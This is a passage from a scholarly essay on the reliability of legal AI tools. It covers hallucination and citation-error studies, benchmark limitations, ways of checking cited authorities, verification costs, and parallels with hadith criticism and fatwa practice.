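The most quoted figures are also the oldest. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models from 2023 more than 800,000 legal questions with verifiable answers. GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the tasks ranged from naming the author of an opinion to saying whether two cases were in tension.

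These numbers describe models that worked without a legal database and that their developers replaced long ago, so they don't show how often current products err. According to LLRX, it is more instructive that the newer models in the study did better, and such improvement is fairly consistent from one generation to the next.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested that expectation on eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, similar to filings in which courts had found invented citations. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two case-law databases. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if its name and its reference belonged to different cases.

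About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average document had about eleven citations. If errors are independent, a document of that length has a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 53% chance at the 6.57% rate. Liu and colleagues did not count citations to real cases that fail to support the claim they are cited for, so the share of bad citations must be higher.

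A lawyer who tested ChatGPT carefully in the summer of 2024 would therefore have had a record that was too favourable by the end of 2025, although the product's name was the same. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the figure for GPT-5.1 is also out of date and may be too high or too low for today's ChatGPT.

### Tests of legal research products

Legal research products search a legal database before they answer, and their vendors once promised that this would nearly eliminate hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction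 or date, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false assumption about the law.

Lawyers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning it cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond, gave irrelevant information or cited nothing for its main points.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded | Incorrect or misgrounded, as a share of complete answers |
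|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |

The last column is calculated from the others by division, and it changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the other columns because it seldom gave a complete answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not cases and statutes. When it did answer and cite a source, it was wrong or misgrounded almost as often as it was right.

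The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor searching contributed to 47% of the faulty answers from Lexis+ AI, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search had found the right material. One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error.

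Magesh and colleagues set out to show that searching a database had not solved the problem, and they do so convincingly. They do not claim to have measured how often a typical lawyer would receive a bad answer. They deliberately chose difficult questions, and only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. Even for difficult questions, a measured rate of 33% on a sample of 202 is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 40%.

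The figures describe software from March to May 2024. These products run on the vendors' servers, and their answers, especially those from Lexis+ AI, were already changing during the study. Lawyers can no longer use the versions in the table, even if current products have the same names. Articles about legal AI still regularly cite the 17% and 33% figures, usually without the date.

Tests from 2026 are fewer and less formal. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes several by researchers at Stanford. The researchers asked a Westlaw tool for surveying statutes to find every federal crime in the US Code. It found fewer than half as many provisions as Gemini Deep Research, a general Google product, and made up 121 provisions. On a task of classifying state unemployment insurance provisions, Westlaw and Lexis tools did 4% to 39% worse than standard retrieval-augmented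 generation on a measure that combines missed provisions with false ones.

In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked the Westlaw tool to compare state laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pension funding, and for Tennessee it gave no answer, although Tennessee has an open meetings law. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states.

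This was a single request, so it can show that a current product still makes serious mistakes but not how often it makes them. Ho also co-wrote the study by Magesh and colleagues, and his laboratory has built its own statutory research system, so results from an unconnected group would be valuable. Even so, the comparison should discourage judges from assuming that a product made for lawyers has the better record.

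### Where a good score stops applying

A score measures performance on one task and can be useless as a guide to a slightly different one. Ho and Martin report that the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal reasoning tasks. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) reports a test, built from 1,000 US judicial opinions, in which models must supply the right citation from memory. Even the strongest of 20 models scored below 7 out of 100 on finding and completing citations. A scholar who knew only one of these results would have a badly mistaken picture of AI's legal abilities.

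*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) modifies CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a US judgment that cites an earlier case, then picks from five options the holding for which the court cited it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six language models Demir tried, got 88.2% right on the original test. Demir then added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

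Gemini's accuracy fell to 78.4%. When the right holding was missing, it chose a wrong one 38% of the time, and the other language models did so 62% to 86% of the time. The original 88% is therefore a poor guide to performance when no suitable authority exists, which is when a judge most needs to know that. Demir tested mostly small, inexpensive models and gave them little time to reason, so larger ones might do better. The gaps were also artificial, whereas in practice an authority may be missing because a court has overruled it or it never existed.

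Memorisation can also inflate a score, because judgments are public and the test cases may have been in the models' training data. When Demir showed the models the citation without the passage, the strongest still picked the right holding in about three of four questions, compared with one in five by guessing. Hiding the names and citations lowered scores by less than six points, so the models did not depend on recognising a case. But a researcher asking about an obscure ruling or an unpublished fatwa should expect less help from what a model has memorised.

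Test questions also tend to be tidier than real ones. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks supply the relevant facts in good order, without distractions. They call the resulting scores an upper bound, because people without lawyers leave out material facts, bury others and start from popular misconceptions. In their small experiment with law exam questions, three models did worse when the questions had such flaws. A judge who frames the question is closer to test conditions than a mufti who pastes a worried believer's letter into a chatbot, even though the mufti is also an expert.

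Williams takes the doubt further, arguing that a generated document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a population, so a judgement about one output does not generalise. This is too strong if it means that testing can reveal nothing about the next answer, because questions fall into kinds, and a tool that gets half of 200 bankruptcy deadlines wrong will probably get other deadlines wrong. Williams is more convincing about omissions. To count the authorities that an answer missed, a tester needs a complete list of those it should have included, and for most legal questions nobody has such a list.

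### Marking answers that experts dispute

Tests are most informative on questions whose answers are easy to mark, which are rarely the questions scholars most want help with. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that the tasks that would change the legal profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and so the most prone to exaggerated claims. For example, anyone with a law library can check who wrote an opinion, but whether a brief is persuasive depends partly on the judge who reads it.

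Competent people disagree even about fairly definite answers. To test their marking, Magesh and colleagues had a second marker grade 48 answers without seeing the original marks, and the two markers agreed on 85.4% of them. The remaining 14.6% is nearly as large as the best tool's 17% error rate. Disagreements can run in both directions, so they do not overturn the finding that the tools often erred. But such marking cannot reliably distinguish a 3% error rate from a 6% one.

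In fiqh, researchers can usually mark the division of an estate as correct or incorrect by the rules of one school, but they cannot do the same for a ruling on a new financial contract that some qualified jurists regard as forbidden interest and others allow. They can still test whether a model reports each side's position accurately. A Hanafi mufti who needs the Maliki view could use a record of such tests, but it gives him no reason to believe the model's answer about which side is correct.

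### Why good records are scarce

New York's courts and bar associations have repeatedly asked for evidence that would justify relying on a tool, including error rates and independent tests. Williams finds that these error rates and tests do not exist, and that the state bar association admits this. Existing studies measure how often a tool fails, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reader is to notice them. Courts cannot fill the gap by counting cases in which somebody filed invented citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no such problem.

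In *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues explain the shortage of evidence by looking at who could produce it. Vendors have the money and technical skill, but they also want to sell their products. They can choose easy questions or report an average that hides a weak area. One company, Paxton AI, announced more than 94% accuracy on a test that asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that only check which words appear in a text get nearly perfect scores on that test.

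Thomson Reuters responded to the 33% finding by disclosing, for the first time, an internal error rate of 10%. Both numbers could be correct, since the company may have used easier or more typical questions. But Thomson Reuters, unlike Magesh and colleagues, did not publish its questions, so outsiders cannot tell what the 10% refers to.

Law firms could test the tools on the real questions they see every day. But a firm that discovers which tool works best has an advantage over its competitors and little reason to share the finding. Client confidentiality also keeps real questions from academics and vendors, and vendors may not be able to see how clients use their products. Academics often cannot get access to the products. Ho and Martin mention that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of other efforts to compare providers.

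Legal answers are also expensive to test, because trained lawyers have to read each one and its sources. The rules on eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year, whereas a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in one city shows it in every other. Guha and colleagues observe that a proper test of answers about eviction might need new questions for every county every year. Publishing the questions makes a test credible but reduces how long it stays useful, because developers may then train on them, deliberately or not.

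Guha and colleagues match their proposals to the money available. With ample funding, a public body could test products regularly, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for face recognition software. With less funding, an industry consortium could share the work, though its largest members would probably shape the tests around their own needs. With little funding, researchers could concentrate on areas where the information would help most. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) gives bankruptcy and child custody as examples, because people with these problems are especially likely to use an ordinary chatbot.

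The public model is the most attractive, because a regular programme can keep up with changing products and keep some test questions unpublished. It would be expensive, and Guha and colleagues themselves doubt whether a federal body could write good tests of state law. Fatwa councils may find the task easier than courts do. A council with an archive of real questions and approved answers could leave some of them unpublished and use those to test each new version of a chatbot. This would show how often the chatbot agrees with that council, which is the record the council's own muftis need.

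Without such programmes, individual users have to track error rates themselves. Williams notes that New York's legal aid programmes have been left to do this. If an office checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%, but that estimate applies only to the kind of question the office asks and only until the vendor next updates the model.

### The missing error rates of human scholars

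Nobody has measured how often judges, law clerks or muftis are wrong either, yet people believe them every day. Appeal statistics do not give an error rate for judges, because losing parties appeal only some decisions and a reversal may reflect a reasonable disagreement. If people should believe only sources with a measured error rate, they should not believe nearly all human experts.

The scattered evidence on human performance is unflattering. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found several errors in briefs that lawyers had filed in state supreme courts before language models existed. In 2009, a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation. Ho and Martin describe a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in roughly 75% of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40%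 of one colleague's answers. However, the professors' preferences don't measure accuracy, and one colleague's results don't show how the profession performs.

In a 2010 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer included a 43-page list of federal officials whom the president could remove only for good cause. For a more direct comparison, Ho and Martin gave the task of compiling such a list to STARA, the statutory research system from Ho's laboratory. In under an hour, it found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of these, whom Breyer's chambers had missed, was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

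These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who would reject AI because it sometimes errs. A judge choosing between a tool and a tired clerk should ask which does better on the task, and the tool may well be better at searching statutes exhaustively. But AI does not gain a record of correct answers because human scholars lack one. A scholar who has no accuracy figures for either AI or human scholars still needs some other reason to believe each of them.

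A mufti's colleagues usually have more to go on than his record of correct answers. They know his training, have argued with him and have seen how he handles difficult questions. Human abilities also tend to go together, so a short record can support a broad conclusion. A clerk who can analyse a difficult point of bankruptcy law will almost certainly know that a state court cannot reverse the US Supreme Court. The Westlaw tool in the 2024 tests answered some questions well but made that mistake on another. Its successes were weaker evidence about the next task than a clerk's would have been, so a judge needs more test results for software than for a person, and needs them for each type of task.

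## Checking the sources behind an answer

A scholar who knows nothing about a tool's past accuracy can still test one of its answers by looking up the sources it cites. The test is stronger if the scholar checks more than whether a cited case exists, because a real case may lack the quoted words, fail to support the claim, or no longer be good law.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, combine the necessary checks in one relation, which they call *warrant*. They write it W(c, a, k), where c is a claim, a is the authority behind it, and k is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. W(c, a, k) holds only if

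- a exists and contains any words the answer quotes from it;
- a supports c;
- a has the legal status that the answer gives it;
- a is current on the date in k; and
- a applies in the circumstances in k.

An authority must meet all five conditions to warrant a claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz require warrant only for claims whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does, such as claims about a deadline or a right. For lawyers' tools, they require it for statements that would need a citation in a legal memo.

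### Whether the source exists and contains the quotation

*Mata v. Avianca* is the standard example of fabricated sources. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury, and his lawyers' brief cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Searching a law database for the six titles would have exposed the problem within minutes.

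The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Demir reports that the database had 2,203 court matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Williams reports a slightly higher total, over 2,293, but gives no date.

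The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) explains that many invented citations escape notice, courts do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach the legal databases. The trend is less clear. Liu and colleagues wrote that the number of affected filings was growing steadily, but Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research in which cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall may mean that lawyers have become more careful, or that courts have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

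Finding a hadith in a book does not prove that the Prophet said it. The saying "Seek knowledge, even in China" appears in many books, including one in which the twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Jawzi collected forged reports. A careless reader who searched for the wording would find it and could take the result as confirmation.

Quotations need a separate check, because a model can attach invented words to a real decision. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. Like one of the lawyers in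 *Mata*, he used a model to check its own output, which added almost no evidence that the quotations were accurate.

Requiring an exact match is a good way to check a quotation from a statute or the Quran, but it is too strict for hadith. Early transmitters often passed on the sense of a report rather than its precise words, so the same report appears in several wordings. A mismatch is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the model made up the quotation.

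### Whether the source supports the claim

Demir counted 933 matters, or 42% of the 2,203 in Charlotin's database, that involve a misgrounded citation, meaning a citation to a real authority that does not support the point. Magesh and colleagues found that tools that search a legal database before answering also produce misgrounded answers.

Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania defamation suit in which a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement and where it came from. The case is real and its name matches its reference, so a reader would have to read the decision to discover that it contains nothing on that point.

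Support also comes in degrees. Taranukhin and Shwartz call it *direct* when the source states the claim and the case meets all its conditions, and *partial* when the source supports only a narrower claim. Support is *inferential* when reaching the claim takes a further legal step, such as applying a definition. The support for the Jordanian fatwa department's answer about adhesive and ablution is closest to inferential, because al-Nawawi wrote about wax and dough. A mufti who checks the citation will find the passage, but must also accept the reasoning that extends it to glue.

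A source may also contradict the point or not address it, and on some questions valid authorities conflict. When they conflict, a lawyer may still use one to argue for a change in the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz consider such an argument warranted if the lawyer states the current law accurately, presents the change as an argument and discloses the opposing authorities.

### What authority the source has, and whether it is still in force

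An answer may quote a dissenting judge accurately but present the dissent as the court's ruling. Comparing the quotation with the source will not reveal the mistake, because the words are there. The reader has to notice who wrote them and in what role. The same problem arises with religious texts. The Talmud preserves many rulings of the school of Shammai, but Jewish law almost always follows the school of Hillel, so an answer could quote a Shammaite ruling word for word and still misstate the law.

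Authorities can also become outdated. One of Taranukhin and Shwartz's test questions asks whether the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs challenges to abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court applied that standard for thirty years and overruled *Casey* in 2022. Much legal writing still describes the old rule, and a model trained on that writing may repeat the rule.

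*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models answered well on established contract principles and older case law but made errors on the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act, which governs when a court will order someone to perform a contract. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%, so a model's confidence was no guide to whether the law had changed.

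Religious law changes too. The Catholic Code of Canon Law of 1917 forbade cremation, but the 1983 Code permits it unless someone chooses it for reasons contrary to Christian doctrine. In a hadith in Muslim's collection, the Prophet says that he used to forbid visiting graves and now permits it. A mufti who found only an earlier report of the prohibition would have an authentic text that no longer applies.

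To check whether a precedent is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists how later courts have treated that precedent. The leading citators belong to commercial databases. CourtListener, the large free collection that Liu and colleagues used, does not show whether a precedent is still good law. A person without a subscription can often confirm that a case exists and read it, but may not learn that a court has overruled it.

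### Whether it applies: a deadline for an appeal

In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks an LLM whether they have 30 days to appeal. The LLM's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, is binding and in force, and sets a 30-day limit. But the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, and the Department is a federal agency.

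The cited rule supports the claim "ordinary civil appeals are due within 30 days" but not the claim "your appeal is due within 30 days". If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have been warranted. The two cases differ only in k, so a list of verified citations cannot by itself show that an answer is sound.

An answer that gives too short a deadline can do harm, even if it makes some people file early. In the example, the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, so the 60 days run until 30 June. A person who asked on 5 June and believed the answer would give up an appeal they still had more than three weeks to file.

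Taranukhin and Shwartz piloted their scheme on six questions they devised. They wrote three answers to each: one stating a general rule without conditions, one refusing to help, and one stating the rule with its conditions. The 18 answers yielded 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All the answers passed the checks for existence and relevance. The table shows the counts of published labels by answer.

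| Type of answer | Claims warranted | Suitable response to the user |
|---|---|---|
| General rule without conditions | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Rule with its conditions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the pilot's answers themselves, with these faults in mind, rather than testing a deployed system, so the results don't measure how often real products go wrong. The results do show that a set of answers can get a perfect score for citing real, relevant sources even when five of six confident answers are misleading. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would matter less if it rarely changed how systems ranked on real output.

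### What automatic checkers catch

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI can do it. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 LLM-generated statements of case holdings. There were five kinds of error: a case that does not exist, a case name paired with the reference for a different case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a misstated holding.

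They then gave several models tools for searching the web and CourtListener and tested them on 390 of the excerpts. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. It had the best F1 score, a kind of average of the two percentages, at 68.8%.

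GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Much of the difficulty with page numbers arose because only Westlaw and LexisNexis supply the official ones for many decisions, so the software could not check them.

About a quarter of the citations in the collection were wrong, far more than in an ordinary brief. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags. Suppose 66 of 1,000 citations are false, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. On a rough calculation that treats every flag as one citation, Claude Code would catch about 41 of the false ones, miss 25 and wrongly flag about 60 sound ones. Such a checker can show a clerk where to look, but the clerk still has to check each flag, and a brief with no flags may still contain false citations.

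Some false alarms occur because the database lacks the case. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%. The problem is smaller in Canada because CanLII, a free public database, holds nearly all court decisions since 2001.

A model's apparent error rate can also depend on how complete the database is. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four commercial models 100 questions on Ukrainian law. A program extracted the statutes cited in the 400 answers and looked each one up in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. Any statute missing from the database counted as a hallucination.

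| Database | Citation records | Apparent share of hallucinated citations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | about 467,000 | 15% to 21% |
| The same source, rebuilt ten weeks later | about 331 million | 0.1% to 1.1% |

The answers were identical in both rows. In the smaller database, rarely cited provisions were usually missing. If a database contains a random share p of all citation records, a provision that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the database contains one record in a thousand, a provision with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear, while one with 100 citations has about a 10% chance.

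Ovcharov looked up 54 provisions that the smaller database had flagged in the answers of a fifth system, and all 54 were real. The larger database flagged only four across the whole experiment. Two had article numbers beyond the end of their codes, so the models had made them up. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not tell. With the larger database, the four models' scores were too close to tell the models apart using 100 questions.

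Ovcharov works for a legal AI company, but the paper corrects its first version, which presented the higher figures as evidence of hallucination. The paper's warning also applies to religious texts. A checker that searched only the six best-known Sunni hadith collections would flag a report as invented if it appeared in Ibn Abi Shayba's ninth-century collection but not in those six.

A second model can also filter out some wrong citations. Demir tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted the best language model's choice of a holding only if a decision model agreed. People would have to review the cases where the two disagreed.

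### How hadith critics checked a chain of transmission

Hadith scholars working generations after the Prophet Muhammad's death could not compare a report of his words with the original, so they examined its isnad, the chain of people said to have transmitted it. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* counts these chains among the features that make fiqh a productive test-bed for legal AI.

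The first report in al-Bukhari's collection, that actions are judged by intentions, shows what a chain looks like. Al-Bukhari had it from al-Humaydi, who had it from Sufyan ibn Uyayna, from Yahya ibn Sa'id, from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim, from Alqama ibn Waqqas. Alqama heard the caliph Umar repeat it from the pulpit, and Umar had heard the Prophet say it. A critic examines such a report in four steps:

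1. *Names.* The critic identifies every transmitter. A link such as "a man told me" normally makes the report weak, because nobody can assess an unknown man.
2. *Reliability.* Biographical dictionaries describe each transmitter's character and accuracy. Critics tested accuracy by comparing his reports with those of other students of the same teacher. A man who often differed from the rest had a poor memory or was careless.
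3. *Continuity.* The critic checks whether each person could have heard the next. Muslim, the compiler, thought it enough that two reliable people had lived at the same time and could have met, while later scholars understood al-Bukhari to require evidence of a meeting. Some transmitters concealed a gap with the vague word "from", so critics expected them to say "I heard".
4. *The text.* The critic compares the wording with other versions and with better-attested reports, since a sound chain can carry a faulty text.

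The eleventh-century critic al-Khatib al-Baghdadi found such a fault in a report about ablution. Two students of the same teacher quoted the Prophet as saying, "Perform the ablution thoroughly; woe to the heels from the Fire." The teacher's other students attributed the first half to the Companion Abu Hurayra and only the warning about heels to the Prophet. The two students had merged Abu Hurayra's comment into the quotation, an error that LLMs also make.

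Legal citations form a similar trail. A fatwa may cite a modern manual, which cites a medieval commentary, which cites a hadith, and a reader can follow these back to find where the meaning changed. But because the documents survive, the reader can also skip the intermediate ones and open the earliest, so the character of the people who cited it matters very little.

A language model keeps no record of which training texts lie behind a given sentence. In a hadith critic's terms, an answer from the model alone rests on "somebody said". A tool that searches for documents before answering can name one as its source, but the model is still the last transmitter between that document and the reader.

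The comparison with isnad fails when the chain is missing. Critics set aside a report with no chain because they had little reason to believe that the Prophet said the words. A model's statement about the law may still have excellent support in a statute, and a reader can find that support without knowing where the model got the statement. A transmitter's character also has no clear equivalent in software. Critics distrusted all the reports of a known liar, but a model that invents cases on one subject may be accurate on another.

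A jurist also needs more than an isnad. It helps establish whether the Prophet spoke the words, but the jurist must still determine what they mean, whether a later report replaced them and whether they cover the case. Forgers could attach respectable chains to invented texts, as a language model can today. Historians still disagree about how well the critics detected such forgeries. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that jurists had extended many chains backwards to reach the Prophet, whereas Harald Motzki later traced some of the material to the first Islamic century.

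### Authorities that the answer leaves out

All these checks start from something in the answer. Williams distinguishes errors of *commission*, such as a false quotation, from errors of *omission*, such as a missing controlling case. A reader can check a quotation against the record, but nothing in the answer shows that a case is missing. Williams concludes that a reader can find omissions only by redoing the work, so reviewing the output is never enough. He reports that a New York judge considers the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

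An answer can have a good citation and still be wrong because of what it omits, as the answer about the appeal deadline was when it left out the 60-day provision. A reader who opened Rule 4 would probably notice this omission, since the exception comes immediately after the general rule. If the exception were in another statute, the reader could check every citation and find nothing wrong.

Redoing all the work is the surest remedy, but a second, independent search is cheaper and gives some idea of what is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool lists 12 relevant authorities, a clerk working separately finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The clerk found two-thirds of the tool's authorities. If she also found two-thirds of all the relevant ones, there are about 15:

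N ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 14, so about one is probably still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. In legal research, the estimate is likely to be too low because both searches tend to find the famous cases and miss the obscure ones. The method also fails if the clerk has seen the tool's list before searching.

### The cost of checking

Thorough checking may take as much time as the tool saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, challenges the common claim that generative AI will make legal practice much cheaper. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he summarises the paradox as the hypothesis that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of verification, so the net value will often be negligible.

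The following numbers are invented for illustration. A lawyer needs a memo citing 20 authorities, which would take 360 minutes to research and write by hand. An AI tool produces a draft in 30 minutes. For each authority, confirming that it exists takes 3 minutes, and making all the checks takes 15. Replacing a bad authority takes another 20 minutes.

| Way of working | Drafting | Checking | Replacing | Total minutes |
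|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 360 | included | 0 | 360 |
| AI, existence check only | 30 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| AI, all checks, no faults found | 30 | 300 | 0 | 330 |
| AI, all checks, two faults found | 30 | 300 | 40 | 370 |

Nearly all the time saved comes from skipping the checks that would catch a misgrounded or outdated authority. When two faults need repair, the tool saves time only if fully checking each authority takes less than (360 − 30 − 40) / 20 = 14.5 minutes.

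Whether the paradox holds in practice depends on these times, which Yuvaraj did not measure. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) criticises his article for offering no new empirical evidence and for saying, in effect, that AI sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that checking is quick. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to label 1,500 to 3,000 claim-authority pairs, or 2.5 to 10 minutes per pair. That is below the break-even point in the example, but these experts would work within a narrow field and have the sources at hand.

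Answers from newer models may take more work to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models include more citations per document and cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder to find, and readers are less likely to know them.

Automatic checkers reduce the work of checking sources but don't eliminate it. According to the summary of his study in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj doubts that automated systems solve the problem, since they may have the same faults as the tools they check. The results of Liu and colleagues support his doubt when the errors are wrong page numbers or subtle misstatements. But most of the models they tested found over 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names, which leaves people more time to read the decisions that do exist.

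The paradox is weakest when a scholar uses AI only to find sources. A mufti who asks for hadith on a subject, or a judge who asks for precedents, would have to read the results anyway as part of their research.

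## Fitting a rule to the case and the person

An answer can cite a genuine, current authority and still be wrong for the person who asked. The answer about the appeal deadline, for example, was wrong because the opponent was a federal agency. A scholar therefore also needs reason to believe that the system had the relevant facts and weighed them correctly.

### Context in a court case

Lawyers call a fact *material* if it makes a difference to the legal result. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe compensation to a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a dead snail. The rule clearly didn't depend on the snail, but it might have depended on the bottle being sealed and opaque, which kept anyone from inspecting the drink. Three years later, the Privy Council applied the decision to the case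 of a man who had developed a skin disease from chemicals in his woollen underwear, which had not come in a sealed container. How far a precedent reaches depends on which of its facts later courts treat as material, and the original judgment often leaves that open.

The choice of statute can depend on facts too. Linna and Linna note that a judge must establish the parties' legal status before preferring a special law to a general one, so matching keywords is not enough. For example, a farmer who buys a van for both the family and the farm may or may not count as a consumer. Someone also has to prove the facts. A search of legal texts cannot show whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time. Where the evidence is too weak, rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses.

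Some laws are strict rules that make a few facts decisive, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Others are open standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which leave the judge to work out which facts count. LLMs might help estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* explores that use for negligence, consent and contracts, but cautions that the results need validation and can depend on the prompt.

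Judges have already tried using AI in a similar way to interpret words. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although the appeal did not depend on it.

### Context in a fatwa

A mufti needs some facts that a court would usually ignore, such as local custom, which often determines what an act or a phrase means. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) quotes at length al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist who told muftis not to cling to the rulings in books they had studied all their lives. He said that when someone arrives from another region, the mufti should find out the custom there and rule by it, even if it differs from his own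 custom or his books. For example, a husband might use a phrase that people in his town understand as a divorce but people elsewhere take as an insult, so the ruling on his marriage could depend on which custom the mufti applies.

Necessity can suspend a prohibition. The Quran forbids eating carrion but excuses a person driven to it by hunger, so a mufti has to know how hungry the person is and whether there is other food.

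Muftis also consider what will happen if people follow their advice. Ibn al-Qayyim relates that his teacher Ibn Taymiyya stopped a companion from rebuking Mongol soldiers for drinking wine, because the wine kept them from killing and looting. Ibn Taymiyya still considered wine unlawful, but he thought that enforcing the prohibition at that moment would cause something worse. Jurists, especially Malikis, also restrict otherwise lawful acts that tend to lead to harm.

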